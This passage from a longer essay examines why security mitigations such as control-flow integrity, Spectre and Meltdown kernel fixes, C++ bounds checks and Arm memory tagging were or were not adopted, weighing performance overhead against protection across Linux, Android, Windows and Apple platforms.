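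On Google's Android phones, the share of C and C++ files with checks on indirect calls rose from about 2.7% to 7% in Android 10 (2019), 20.1% in Android 11, 26.8% in Android 12 and 28.7% in Android 13 (2022). Shadow stacks arrived a year later but reached 31.6%. Only about 15.5% of files had both. Samsung's phones had lower rates because Samsung adds many of its own files, most of which had no CFI.

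In 2022 the rate was about 0.22% in Debian and 0.08% in Ubuntu, with no upward trend. These figures may be too high, and the true rate could be close to zero. When Houy and Bartel tested the tool on Linux releases from before Clang had CFI, it wrongly flagged 110 of 80,770 files, or 0.14%. All 110 were kernel modules, and most of the files it flagged in newer releases also belonged to the kernel.

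The same systems all had non-executable memory and address randomization, and their programs were position-independent, so Debian and Ubuntu were willing to adopt mitigations and had accepted small slowdowns before. CFI slowed the one large program with published figures about as little, but the two distributions still didn't adopt it. This supports Szekeres and colleagues' explanation, if compatibility includes the work of building software differently. The ordinary version of GCC doesn't offer CFI, so developers would have to rebuild the compiler first. With Clang, they need slow whole-program linking and have to either find the type mismatches that would crash a working program or keep a list of exceptions. In a Linux distribution, the developers of each program must do much of this work.

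Houy and Bartel also suggest that CFI may be too difficult even for security specialists, because GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, had no higher rates than Google's. But GrapheneOS reuses 84–99.5% of Google's files, so its rates mostly reflect Google's decisions.

### Buying adoption with a weaker check

*SoK: On the Effectiveness of Control-Flow Integrity in Practice* (Becker, Hollick and Classen, 2024) examined Windows and Android. In two Windows builds, only 2.63% of files lacked protection. On 33 Android images from seven companies, up to 94% of programs and 93% of libraries lacked it, depending on the type of CFI, and coverage had stopped growing.

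Control Flow Guard, the loose check, covered about 97% of Windows, while the strict check never reached a third of Android. Microsoft controls its own code more fully than a phone maker does, which explains some of the gap. But even on Google's own phones, which lack Samsung's additions, the rate was only 28.7%. The difference in design would produce such a gap, because Control Flow Guard accepts any listed function and so lets companies build components separately.

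Microsoft later tried to restore the precision with eXtended Control Flow Guard, which added a check on each function's signature, much like Clang's. McGarr reports that Microsoft never fully put it into use and has now deprecated it. Counting the systems that have "control-flow integrity" would hide these differences, since the most widely adopted version blocks the least. A forecast of whether people will accept the burdens of a safety measure should therefore also estimate how much of the original measure they will keep.

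### Objections to the weak version

Critics of loose CFI argue that it offers only the appearance of protection. Researchers used to report the share of destinations a check ruled out, which was above 99% for nearly every design. Burow and colleagues point out that the remaining 1% is often enough for an attack. In *Control-Flow Bending*, Carlini, Barresi and colleagues write that loose CFI doesn't stop attacks, and they found limits even in the strictest check that a fixed list of destinations allows. Partial coverage is also a problem. Every Android program that Becker and colleagues analysed relied on unprotected libraries, which in their view makes the checks ineffective.

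O'Callahan (2016) objected to the whole approach, arguing in a blog post that attackers would probably win and that each stricter check would add complexity and overhead. O'Callahan also argued that anyone who deployed CFI should be able to undo it later, which isn't possible when it is built into processors. The post's preferred alternative was to write new code in Rust, a language that prevents most memory errors.

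Defenders of CFI answer that it only has to make attacks harder. Tolvanen, quoted in The Hacker News (2018), conceded that CFI doesn't stop an attacker from changing a function pointer, but said that having fewer valid destinations makes the bug "more difficult" to exploit in practice. Houy, Kreyssig and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Guideline and Taxonomy to LLVM's Control Flow Integrity*, tested this on four real vulnerabilities, each of a different type. They ran public exploits against the vulnerable software compiled with and without Clang's checks, and CFI blocked two of the four. That isn't a success rate, because they chose one example of each type and the exploits weren't necessarily written to get around CFI. We can also infer little from it about Control Flow Guard, which is looser.

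The best evidence of Control Flow Guard's effect is how attackers reacted. McGarr says that it did affect exploitation and that attackers began to avoid it by corrupting return addresses. They would have had little reason to change methods if its loose check had not made their work harder. How much harder is unclear, and the extra work may have been small once they had a reliable new method.

The critics worry that a weak version will replace a strong one. That happened for indirect calls, where Microsoft gave up on the stricter check, but not for returns. There, Microsoft moved from the failed software version to hardware shadow stacks, which are stricter than the labels of 2005.

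## Spectre and Meltdown: fixes that cost tens of percent

Debian and Ubuntu hardly used control-flow integrity, although it slowed Chrome by a few percent at most. Around the start of 2018, the developers of the Linux kernel, which both systems run on, turned on a mitigation that slowed some jobs by far more. It protected against Meltdown, a flaw that researchers made public in January 2018 along with another called Spectre. Both flaws were in processors, not programs, and all the major manufacturers had sold chips with at least one of them.

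### Speculative execution

A processor can calculate much faster than it can fetch data from main memory. When it reaches an "if" whose condition depends on data that hasn't arrived yet, it predicts the outcome from earlier ones and carries on without waiting. This is called speculative execution, and it saves time when the prediction is right. Otherwise, the processor discards the results and goes back to the "if".

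The processor doesn't undo everything, though. Data it fetched along the way stays in the cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor's calculating units. Programs can detect this because reading cached data takes less time.

Behrens (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Performance of Mitigating Transient Execution Attacks*, explains the first version of Spectre with a few lines of code. The victim program checks that an index is smaller than the size of an array. If it is, the program reads the byte at that index, multiplies it by 256 and reads the resulting position in a second array. An attack goes like this:

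1. The attacker runs the code many times with valid indexes, so the processor starts to predict that the check will succeed.
2. The attacker forces the array's size out of the cache and supplies an index far past the end of the array.
3. While the processor waits for the size, it carries on as if the check had succeeded. It reads a secret byte from beyond the array, say 83, and fetches position 83 × 256 = 21,248 of the second array.
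4. The size arrives and the check fails. The processor discards both results, but position 21,248 is still in the cache.
5. The attacker times a read of each of the 256 possible positions. The fast one reveals that the secret byte was 83.

The victim program has no memory error. Its check is correct, and on paper the forbidden read never happened.

Meltdown is simpler. In 2017, every running program's memory map included the kernel's memory, marked as off limits. When a program tried to read it, affected processors, most of them Intel's, briefly computed with the data before blocking the access. This left the same kind of trace in the cache, so any program could read the kernel's memory.

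*A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) explains why Meltdown was much easier to remove from new chips than Spectre. In Meltdown, the processor lets a program use data that the program isn't permitted to read, and a chip designer can prevent the leak by substituting a dummy value for that data. In Spectre, the victim program has permission to read the memory, but a wrong prediction makes it do so when it shouldn't. Preventing that requires changes to both hardware and software.

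New designs didn't help people who already owned the chips, and they couldn't turn off speculation without losing much of their processors' speed. Most mitigations therefore do extra work at the boundaries between programs that must be kept isolated from each other, by clearing leftover data or removing secrets from the memory map. Others block speculation at particular points in the code. The overhead depends on how often a program crosses a boundary or reaches one of those points.

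### Page-table isolation

Operating systems mitigated Meltdown with kernel page-table isolation. A page table is the processor's map of a program's memory. Page-table isolation gives each program two maps, a full one for when the kernel is running and one that omits almost all of the kernel for when the program is running. Whenever the program asks the kernel to do something, such as read a file, the processor has to switch to the full map and then back.

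*The current state of kernel page-table isolation* (Corbet, 2017) described the work two weeks before Meltdown became public. Developers had posted the first patches at the end of October, and by December 20 there were 51. Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, expected to add them even to old versions of the kernel. Corbet would normally have expected years of debate over such a basic change, especially one that slowed computers by an estimated 5%. Instead, the developers accepted the first part at a stage when they usually take only important fixes. Corbet concluded that they were working to a deadline.

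The overhead could be much higher than 5%. In *Measuring the Impact of Spectre and Meltdown* (2018), Prout, Arcand and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tested the mitigations for both flaws on a supercomputer. Opening network connections took about 15% longer, or 21% with the laboratory's own firewall. Writing a file one byte at a time took about 50% longer on a local disk and 33% longer on network storage. They chose these tests as worst cases, since well-written programs send data in larger pieces, but said their users ran "a vast amount of unoptimized code".

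The 2013 survey by Szekeres and colleagues found that measures with more than roughly 10% overhead tend not to spread. Page-table isolation breaks that rule on some tests but not others. Calculation-heavy programs are the hardest test for canaries and control-flow integrity but the easiest for page-table isolation, because they rarely call the kernel. Behrens ran three such tests with and without Linux's default mitigations, and the times usually differed by less than 0.5%. On those tests, page-table isolation meets even the strictest version of the rule. But on a set of tests that constantly call the kernel, the default mitigations slowed older Intel processors by more than 30%, and Linux's developers still kept the mitigations on.

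In tests by Prout and colleagues, by contrast, the two calculation-heavy jobs ran 21% and 16% slower with all the mitigations on. Most of this came from Intel's new microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor, which caused slowdowns of 19% and 15% even with every software mitigation off. Behrens compared kernel settings on the same machine, which misses any slowdown present in both runs. The two sets of results also come from different processors and years, so they don't necessarily conflict. For the owner of an isolated supercomputer, the microcode was the worse problem, because the owner could turn off page-table isolation but couldn't avoid the microcode's slowdown if they needed the update for another reason.

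### Why Linux accepted it

The history of page-table isolation includes something like a controlled comparison, because the design existed before it was used against Meltdown. *A page-table isolation update* (Corbet, 2018) reports a talk by Dave Hansen, who did much of the work. Academic researchers had designed it, under the name KAISER, to stop attackers from locating the kernel in memory, which would help them defeat address randomization. The researchers didn't know about Meltdown when they wrote their paper. They later became one of four groups to discover it independently, and Hansen realised that KAISER would block it.

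So the mitigation and its overhead were much the same before and after, but the threat had grown from leaking addresses to leaking the contents of memory. Linux maps all physical memory in the kernel, so a program that can read the kernel's memory can read every other program's data. The comparison would be better if Linux's developers had rejected KAISER as a defence against address leaks, but they had only a few months to consider it, and nobody knows what they would have decided.

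Who was at risk probably mattered too. Cloud companies rent parts of the same machine to customers who don't trust each other, and keeping those customers separate is part of what they sell. Researchers had shown that an ordinary program could read across this kind of boundary. Every machine with an affected processor had the Meltdown flaw, whereas a canary protects against bugs that a company can hope its own programs don't have.

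The decision was also easier than for control-flow integrity because existing programs kept working without changes, and a small group of kernel developers did all the work instead of thousands of program maintainers. The overhead was temporary too, because the kernel leaves page-table isolation off when it detects a processor without the flaw. Some security developers would have preferred to keep isolation on everywhere, since separate maps also block other attacks.

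Even so, in Corbet's summary of the talk, Hansen said that the people who most need page-table isolation are often the keenest to turn it off, because the most security-sensitive programs tend to be sensitive to speed too. Many of these people would have chosen speed even though the fix that slowed their programs also protected them.

### The STIBP dispute

In November 2018 Linux's developers applied a mitigation for the second version of Spectre too broadly and had to scale it back within weeks. To predict where indirect calls and other computed jumps will go, the processor keeps a table of where each one went last time. In this version of Spectre, an attacker can fill the table with false entries, so that the victim speculatively runs code of the attacker's choice.

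The kernel's developers had protected the kernel by replacing its indirect jumps with a sequence of instructions that avoids the table. The kernel could protect programs from one another by clearing the table when switching between them, but not when simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls hyper-threading, runs two programs on one processor core at the same time. Those programs share the table, and there is no switch between them at which to clear it.

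Intel offered a processor mode called STIBP (single thread indirect branch predictors), which it said stopped one program from controlling another's predictions. *Taming STIBP* (Corbet, 2018) recounts how the kernel developers added it to the upcoming Linux 4.20, on by default, and then to four older versions already in use.

Then people began reporting slow computers. Torvalds found that on existing processors STIBP turned off the prediction of indirect jumps altogether, instead of keeping the two programs' predictions separate. He called this a "go really slow" mode. Performance fell by 50% on some jobs.

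Torvalds complained on the kernel mailing list that nobody had mentioned the size of the slowdown when proposing the STIBP patch. He argued that people who really cared about this kind of attack had already turned off hyper-threading, so a slow default made little sense for everyone else. He said the kernel should "default to something that doesn't kill performance", show a warning once, and let "the crazy people" accept a 50% performance loss to avoid a "theoretical issue". Ingo Molnar, another senior developer, agreed and announced that anyone proposing a patch that turned on a mitigation would now have to include performance measurements. The requirement had been implicit before, but the STIBP patch "flew in under the radar".

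The missing figures weren't entirely the kernel developers' fault. Another developer, Arjan van de Ven, said that Intel and AMD both advised against turning STIBP on by default, but Intel had apparently not written this down. A commenter on Corbet's article, pbonzini, blamed the secrecy around Spectre a year earlier. Some people had known that STIBP was cruder on certain processors than its documentation suggested, but not everyone who needed that information received it.

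The developers removed the patch from three of the four older versions. The fourth, 4.18, no longer received updates, so it kept the slow default. For 4.20, Thomas Gleixner assembled 28 new patches under the subject line "Cure the STIBP fallout". Torvalds accepted them on December 1, according to Phoronix's *Reworked STIBP Code Lands In Linux 4.20 To Fix The Performance*.

With the new default, STIBP applied only to programs that requested it or ran under seccomp, a Linux feature that limits which kernel operations a program can use. Browsers and other software use seccomp to build sandboxes, which are closed-off environments for code that may be hostile. The kernel mostly can't tell which programs trust each other, as the commenter hansendc pointed out, so Gleixner's patches used seccomp as a sign of risk.

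The mitigation was unacceptable when applied to every program, but applying it only to the programs most likely to contain an attacker reduced its blended overhead enough to make it acceptable. The dispute also limits what we can conclude from page-table isolation, because a published attack was not enough to justify every slowdown. Spectre had also been published and crossed a boundary between users, but Torvalds considered this form of it theoretical.

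### Leaving hyper-threading on

The "something that doesn't kill performance" had a precedent. Earlier in 2018 the kernel developers had faced L1 Terminal Fault, a flaw that let one program read recently used data belonging to another on the same core. A related group of flaws, microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), leaks data from small buffers inside the processor. On vulnerable chips, a complete defence against either requires turning off hyper-threading. Linux clears the buffers when the processor crosses a security boundary, but this doesn't stop an attack from a program running on the same core at the same time.

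Linux leaves hyper-threading on. Behrens explains that its developers considered the risk acceptable, given how much speed turning it off would lose. An MDS attacker also can't choose which address to read, which makes the attack harder to use.

Others judged the same risk differently. Corbet and Torvalds both mention security-conscious users who turned hyper-threading off, and Linux has a single setting that does this. Engineers at Google wanted neither option for servers that run many customers' virtual machines. In *Mitigating speculative execution attacks with ASI*, Shahid and Weisse (2022) told a Linux conference that a complete defence would mean clearing several buffers very often and pausing the neighbouring core, and they called the resulting slowdown "unacceptable in realistic scenarios". They proposed address space isolation, a different way of managing memory that would give strong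 protection at much lower overhead.

These choices follow from what each party knew. Someone who runs a single server knows what is on it and who might attack it. The kernel developers were choosing for every Linux machine, including many with only one user, where a slowdown would have added almost no security. A cloud company runs code from strangers, which the attack requires, but it also sells computing power by the hour and may lose a lot of it by turning off hyper-threading.

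Behrens's figures for virtual machines are for Linux's default mitigations, rather than the complete defence that Shahid and Weisse were talking about. With the defaults enabled on the host machine, programs inside a virtual machine ran within about 3% of their speed without them. The overhead is this low partly because Linux's developers decided to leave some protections out of the defaults.

### Loosening the default

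In November 2020 Andrea Arcangeli, a developer at Red Hat, proposed removing the automatic protection for sandboxed programs. He argued that as long as hyper-threading was on, a hostile program in a sandbox could use MDS to attack the rest of the system anyway, so STIBP had become "very expensive window dressing". Linux's developers had accepted the MDS risk for the sake of speed, and that risk was now a reason to drop the protection against another.

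The proposal also covered Speculative Store Bypass, a related flaw that lets an attacker learn recently written data. The only defence is a processor mode that greatly slows programs, and Linux had been applying it to the same two groups of programs.

A year later Kees Cook, who maintained seccomp, sent the change to Torvalds for Linux 5.16. He wrote that the change was "long overdue" and that administrators had already had enough time to set up their own protections. Linux 5.16 came out in January 2022, so the compromise of December 2018 lasted about three years. Since then both mitigations have been opt-in for every program.

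In 2023 Mahmoud Adam asked the maintainers of older kernels to adopt the change, reporting a 30% improvement for demanding jobs in Docker containers, which package programs to run separately on one machine. Ubuntu's developers were slower to accept it. In October 2022 Jeff Lane of Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, proposed the change for its long-term releases, but his colleague Thadeu Lima de Souza Cascardo turned it down an hour later. Cascardo wanted someone to check first that programs that run other people's software would request protection for themselves, and he named two that were missing from Lane's list.

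That worry was reasonable, because Firefox constantly runs untrusted code, and Behrens noted in early 2022 that its releases didn't request the protection. A Firefox developer reported on Mozilla's bug tracker that an earlier slowdown had disappeared with the new kernel. The developer didn't fully follow part of the kernel team's reasoning, but thought Firefox might already have reasonable protection because it blocks programs in its sandbox from finding out how another program's memory is arranged.

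### What new processors fixed

Behrens tested eight types of processor, five from Intel and three from AMD, released between 2014 and 2021. Behrens ran each test many times with Linux's default mitigations, then again while turning them off one after another, to find which caused the slowdown.

| Test | Boundary | Overhead of the default mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Basic kernel operations | Program and kernel | Over 30% on older Intel chips, under 3% on the newest |
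| JavaScript in Firefox | Website and browser | 15–25%, old and new |
| Kernel operations in a virtual machine | Virtual machine and host | Within about 3% |
| Calculation | None | Usually under 0.5%, never over 2% |

The tenfold drop in overhead for kernel operations came from changes to the hardware. Behrens timed the individual mitigations and found they hadn't become much faster. The newest chips didn't need the slowest ones, including page-table isolation, which Linux used only on the two oldest Intel processors tested. AMD's chips were never vulnerable to Meltdown, so their overhead was lower from the start.

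JavaScript had no such improvement, because no manufacturer had fixed the flaws that affect it. About half of its overhead came from defences against the first version of Spectre. For example, Firefox adds an instruction before every array access that replaces an out-of-range index with zero. The instruction itself takes very little time, but it stops the processor from fetching the data until the array's length is known, and the test program accesses arrays many millions of times. The attack relies on the same speculative fetching that speeds up the program, so blocking the attack this way also slows the program.

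Part of the remaining overhead came from the defence against Speculative Store Bypass, which the kernels in the study still applied to Firefox. Intel has reserved a bit to indicate that a processor doesn't have this flaw, but years after the flaw was discovered, Behrens knew of no chip that set it. Linux 5.16 removed this overhead by changing the default, although the flaw remained.

Mozilla's developers accepted an overhead well above 10% in a market where speed is a selling point. A browser's sandbox lets people visit a website without trusting its owner, so the leak threatened a basic promise of the product. The same explanation fits the cloud companies, but it doesn't hold everywhere. Behrens looked at engines for WebAssembly, another format for running strangers' code, and found that most of those in commercial use either relied on site isolation, where the browser runs each website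 as a separate program with its own memory, or seemed to have no defence against these attacks.

Behrens was cautiously optimistic because the flaws whose fixes still slowed new processors were all from the first months of 2018. Manufacturers had quickly fixed later ones in hardware, or software had handled them with negligible slowdown. *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War* (Randal, 2023) is much gloomier. It argues that the usual combination of mitigations protects against only a small share of the known Spectre variants, and that designers keep adding slow partial defences without removing the underlying flaw. Canella and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that some attacks still worked on systems with the official patches.

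Both can be right, since Behrens measured overhead and Randal was writing mainly about protection. Behrens's figures matter more for predicting adoption because they describe what people were running. But they don't measure the overhead of solving the problem. Nobody has accepted that overhead, and Shahid and Weisse's remark suggests that few would with the existing methods.

### Ubuntu's graphics chips and the 2025 controls

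By 2025 some developers were removing mitigations that had been in place for years. Canonical decided to drop Spectre protections from the software that lets programs use Intel's graphics processors (GPUs) for general-purpose computing. The change could make that computing up to 20% faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Disabling Intel Graphics Security Mitigations boosts compute performance*. Intel was already publishing its own builds of this software without the protections.

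After talks with Intel's security team, Canonical said that the kernel already protected against Spectre, so the extra layer of protection did too little to justify the slowdown (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *Ubuntu Disables Spectre/Meltdown Protections*). Anyone who built the software for a modified kernel without the Spectre patches would get a clear warning.

Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, agreed with the decision on the broader ground that these attacks are hard to carry out and attackers have much easier methods. That argument would also justify removing the kernel's protections, which Canonical hadn't proposed. Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, objected that it holds only if researchers have already found all the attacks of this type, although they have kept finding new ones since 2018. Canonical acknowledged that the change might expose unknown flaws,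 so it was accepting a risk it couldn't estimate in return for a measurable gain.

David Kaplan, an engineer at AMD, told a conference in *Attack vector controls for speculation mitigations* (2024) that Linux had more than a dozen settings for processor flaws, and that only a security expert could tell when it was safe to turn one off. He proposed instead asking administrators what they used the computer for. Linux 6.17 included controls of this kind in September 2025 (KernelNewbies, *Linux 6.17*, 2025).

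Linux has five attack vector controls, each for a type of attack. Four cover attacks by a program on the kernel or another program, and by a virtual machine on its host or another virtual machine. The fifth covers attacks between two programs on the same core. *Attack Vector Controls*, in the Linux kernel documentation, lists 18 vulnerabilities and the controls that apply to each. It encourages administrators to turn off irrelevant controls "to recoup system performance". For example, if a server runs only virtual machines that its owner trusts, the owner can turn off the protections against them and keep the rest. When researchers find a new flaw, the kernel developers will assign it to the existing controls, so the owner's choice will still apply.

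Kaplan's 2025 patch kept the existing default settings, except that a kernel built without support for virtual machines no longer protects against attacks from them. Hyper-threading also stays on unless the administrator asks for full protection. In October 2025 Kaplan proposed 56 more patches that would let administrators change these settings without restarting the computer. They could then start a machine with every default protection on and turn off the ones it turned out not to need.

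## Bounds checks, memory tagging and Windows memory integrity

Google, Apple and Microsoft have each turned on a mitigation that slows software somewhat, and how widely each could apply it depended a lot on how much of the product it controlled. The Linux kernel's developers choose defaults for computers that other people own, whereas Google writes the software behind Search and Gmail, owns the servers and pays for the electricity. Apple designs both the iPhone's processor and its operating system, although other companies write most of the apps. Microsoft controls Windows but makes few of the PCs, drivers or games used with it.

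### Bounds checks at Google

A vector is the standard kind of list in C++. If a vector holds ten items, numbered 0 to 9, and a program tries to access item 12, ordinary C++ reads or overwrites whatever is in memory past the end of the list. A bounds check first compares 12 with the length of the list and stops the program, so the result is a crash instead of an intrusion, as with a stack canary. Java, Python, Go and Rust have always checked bounds by default.

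Google's *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company added bounds checks to its existing code. It turned on a "hardened" version of libc++, the library that supplies vectors and other standard data structures, so every program built with the library got the checks without being rewritten.

Google adopted bounds checks in stages. Chrome had them in 2022, and late that year engineers first tried them in the company's other code, in development builds only. They turned the checks on in tests, then in pre-production systems, where they also measured speed, and then in a few live services. By 2024 the checks were on by default across Google's servers, including the parts of Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps where speed matters most. *Safety at Scale* (Yasuda, 2025), slides from a talk by one of the Google engineers involved, reports that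 the tests, the pre-production systems and the live services each turned up roughly a thousand bugs.

Google's bounds checks added an average overhead of 0.30%. They uncovered more than 1,000 bugs, some over a decade old, and Google expects the checks to prevent another 1,000 to 2,000 a year. Segmentation faults, which are crashes caused when a program accesses memory it isn't allowed to use, fell by 30% across Google's live systems. Google attributes this to fixing the bugs that the checks exposed. The checks also disrupted an exercise in which Google's security staff played the attackers.

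So Google made the decision, paid for it, and got much of the benefit. Fewer crashes and easier debugging save engineers' time even if no one attacks. A company that only sells software to others would get less of this benefit, because many of the crashes happen on its customers' machines.

Even so, the decision required measurements across about 100,000 services to answer two worries that Yasuda lists: the overhead, and the chance that bugs which used to cause occasional, mysterious failures would now crash a program every time. Even a 0.3% overhead would take the work of 3,000 machines in a hypothetical fleet of a million servers, and Google says the rollout took a substantial commitment of computing resources.

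A very small number of components stayed opted out, and Google says it is working to reduce that number. Programmers also use explicitly unchecked accesses, which reviewers examine, in a handful of places where speed is critical. Google therefore measured the 0.30% overhead after exempting some of the code that checks would have slowed most. The figure is a good guide to the overhead a company sees in practice, but it doesn't show that checking every access would add as little.

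### Why the old estimates were too high

Google's engineers had expected a much larger overhead. Yasuda wrote in the slides, "We thought that bounds checking would be too expensive for production deployment", and linked to an essay on the subject by Chandler Carruth, a Google compiler engineer who had also overestimated the overhead.

They had some reason to. Microsoft's *STL Hardening* describes an early attempt in the 2005 and 2008 versions of its Visual Studio compiler, which made programs take up to twice as long to run. Users rejected it. But besides comparing an index with a length, Microsoft's version requested extra memory while the program ran, and it changed the layout of the library's data structures in a way that was incompatible with code compiled without the option.

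Research prototypes also gave bounds checking a reputation for high overhead. The two bounds checkers in the 2013 survey by Szekeres and colleagues had average overheads of 60% and 67%. They protected ordinary C pointers, which don't carry a length, so the program has to store the lengths separately and look them up. Hardened libc++ has lower overhead partly because it checks types such as vectors, which already store their length, and leaves raw pointers unchecked. Google's code declares tens of millions of raw pointers. The old figures were too high as a forecast for hardened libc++, but they may have been close for the harder problem of checking raw pointers.

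Compilers had improved as well. If a loop runs from the first item of a list to the last, a good compiler can tell that the index is always valid and delete the check. Yasuda says languages with built-in checks pushed the developers of LLVM, the compiler project Google uses, to get better at this. Google also gives the compiler a record of which parts of a program run most, so it can concentrate on those. Apple's engineers had written an efficient version of the checks, and Google found and removed an unnecessary check, which cut the overhead from 0.35% to 0.30%.

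When Google published the figure, one programmer objected on Mastodon that a slowdown can look small because the program is already slow for other reasons. Carruth replied that the 0.3% covered Google's entire main production fleet, where a small share of very busy services accounts for most of the computing, and that large teams work only on making those services more efficient. This is a good answer for Google, but a company with different programs and a less capable compiler team might well get a different number.

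The decision seems to have changed because someone measured the overhead. The expected overhead had kept bounds checks out of live systems for years, and nobody could correct the estimate without building a good version and running it on real work. If other safety measures have the same history, the record of which ones companies rejected will partly reflect mistaken estimates of overhead.

The same engineers were less willing to accept the overhead of run-time protection against use-after-free bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it back. Yasuda says this overhead has fallen but is still several times that of bounds checks. Google instead extended its compiler's warnings, which add no overhead while a program runs. The warnings would have prevented about 17% of the use-after-free bugs that Google detected in live systems.

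Other companies can now copy the low-overhead part. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) documents the rollout and the collaboration with Apple. Herb Sutter, a prominent member of the C++ standards committee, writes that the 2026 version of the language includes a hardened standard library. Availability may not be enough for wide adoption, though. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software without Memory Safety* (Erlingsson, 2025) lists four other low-overhead protections, including control-flow integrity, each running at scale on some platform. Their use is still "the exception, not the rule", because combining them takes expertise and investment that most software makers don't have.

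### How memory tagging works

Memory tagging uses the processor to catch both overflows and use-after-free bugs. Arm, whose designs are in nearly all phones, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. The processor keeps a tag, a number from 0 to 15, for every 16 bytes of memory. When a program asks for memory, the allocator (the code that hands it out) tags the block and puts the same tag in unused bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on each access.

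Suppose a 64-byte buffer has tag 5 and the block after it has tag 9. A write to byte 65 uses a pointer with tag 5 on memory with tag 9, so the program crashes. If the program frees the buffer and the allocator reuses the memory with tag 12, using the old pointer also crashes the program. With random tags, two blocks have a 1 in 16 chance of sharing a tag, and the bug then goes undetected.

That is weaker than a bounds check, but in *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)*, Noh, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that it is enough to spoil most attacks. Spyware makers sell attacks that cost millions of dollars to develop and rely on using each one many times in secret. If an attack usually crashes its target, the crashes alert the victim and send the phone's maker a report of the bug. The maker can then fix the bug for everyone, so a phone with tagging on also helps people who own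 other phones.

The processor can check in two ways. In synchronous mode it stops the bad access itself. In asynchronous mode it notes the mismatch and lets the program run on until it next calls the kernel, which is usually faster but gives an attacker a short opening. Noh and colleagues measured both on real chips, using two generations of a standard set of test programs:

| Processor | Tests | Synchronous | Asynchronous |
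|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8, fastest core | 2006 | 56% | 8% |
| Google Pixel 8, middle core | 2006 | 23% | 18% |
| Google Pixel 8, low-power core | 2006 | 14% | 8% |
| AmpereOne (server) | 2006 | 10% | Not offered |
| AmpereOne (server) | 2017 | 3% | Not offered |
| Apple M5 (laptop) | 2017 | 2% | Not offered |

The AmpereOne's average slowdown falls from 10% to 3% between the two sets of tests, so the Pixel's 56% and Apple's 2% aren't directly comparable. The Pixel average also includes one program that took 6.64 times as long. Without it, the average would be about 36%, still far above the slowdown from any mitigation that has become a default elsewhere. Apple's average also includes exceptions, such as a compiler test that ran 29% slower on the M5.

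Most of the difference comes from how each company built its chip. On the Pixel's fastest core, synchronous checking makes the processor handle memory writes one after another, and Noh and colleagues traced the worst slowdowns to this. Ampere told them it had already fixed one of its own problems in its next chip. Arm's standard design also reserves about 3% of memory for tags, or 32 gigabytes on a server with a terabyte. Ampere avoids this by storing the tags in bits that normally help correct memory errors.

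For rented servers, *Optimized Memory Tagging on AmpereOne Processors* (2025) separates the data-centre operator's choice to enable the tagging hardware from the choice to use it in each application. Total overhead was a mid-single-digit percentage, but enabling the hardware can slightly slow software even for customers who never use tagging.

### Apple's default and Android's option

Apple decided that memory tagging had to be synchronous and on by default, and then designed hardware that could run it that way without slowing down too much. Apple's September 2025 announcement, *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, says that the company found weaknesses in Arm's original version, worked with Arm on an improved one that came out in 2022, and spent about five years on the project. The protection launched with the iPhone 17 and iPhone Air, and is always on for the kernel and more than 70 system programs.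 Apple's *Operating system integrity* says that it also covers M5 and later chips.

Apple devoted chip area, processor speed and memory to the tags. Its allocators already keep memory for different purposes apart, so it limits the number of checks by tagging only the smaller blocks that they can't separate this way. Because Apple was designing both the allocator and the chip, its engineers could estimate how many checks the system would make and build a processor to handle them.

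Apple says that the vast majority of its users will never face an attack of this kind, which governments and their suppliers aim at a small number of people. Every buyer of an iPhone 17 nevertheless pays for the hardware. Apple can do this because buyers don't see a separate price for the chip, the slowdown is small, and Apple advertises its phones partly on security. Its attack team tried to rebuild earlier spyware attacks and couldn't get any of them working again, although Apple was testing its own product.

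Apple doesn't control other companies' apps, so their developers have to opt in to memory tagging. GrapheneOS complains in *Pixel 11 doesn't yet meet the GrapheneOS security standards* that neither Apple nor Google encourages them to do so.

On Android, Google had the hardware first, in the Pixel 8 of October 2023, but it offered tagging only as an option for developers. Google's Android Developers guide, *Arm Memory Tagging Extension (MTE)*, still describes turning it on for a whole phone as experimental and "not recommended for normal use", because it may make the device slower or less stable. In May 2025 Google announced a setting in Android 16 for journalists, officials and others who expect to be targets (*Advanced Protection*, 2025). SecurityWeek's *Google Ships Android ‘Advanced Protection’ Mode to Thwart Surveillance Spyware* lists memory tagging among the protections the setting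 turns on. Even with the setting on, tagging covers only a small part of the system.

Making the protection opt-in slows only the phones of people who get it, which seems fair and avoids slowing hundreds of millions of others. But it leaves out people who don't know they're targets, and it produces fewer of the crash reports that would help everyone else.

The Pixel's high overhead is an obvious explanation for Google's caution. Google appears to have used Arm's standard cores, so it couldn't tune them as Apple tuned its own. Google also supplies Android to many other manufacturers. EFF, a digital-rights group, noted in an article on Advanced Protection that tagging was only then starting to reach their phones, so a default for all of Android would not have covered most phones.

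Overhead can't be the whole explanation, because GrapheneOS made the opposite choice on the same phones. It began using tagging throughout the operating system within weeks of the Pixel 8's release, and now turns it on by default for the kernel and nearly every core program. It leaves tagging opt-in for most apps that users install, because some of them break. People who install GrapheneOS already care more about security than convenience, so its developers could accept a slowdown and some broken apps that Google might not have wanted to explain to ordinary customers.

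In August 2026 Google reversed course, at least for a while, by launching the Pixel 11 with memory tagging unavailable. GrapheneOS said it couldn't finish its version for the phone and alleged that Google had cut the feature to save money, as Simons (2026) reports in *There's no GrapheneOS for Pixel 11 phones*. A few days later, according to Privacy Guides' *Pixel 11 Has Hardware MTE Support, "May Still Be Usable" for GrapheneOS* (2026), the developers found that the chip had basic support, which Google had disabled. They now thought that Google had removed most of the circuitry that made tagging fast, to save money, and had then turned tagging off because it was too slow. That is a guess by a group that was about to move to Motorola phones, and Google may have had other reasons.

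Google enabled memory tagging on the Pixel 11 in its December update. More than three years after the Pixel 8, Google's own version of Android still uses tagging for only a small portion of the system, and only when the owner has turned on Advanced Protection, according to *Pixel 11 gains the missing security feature that held back GrapheneOS support* (Keverenge, 2026).

### Memory integrity in Windows

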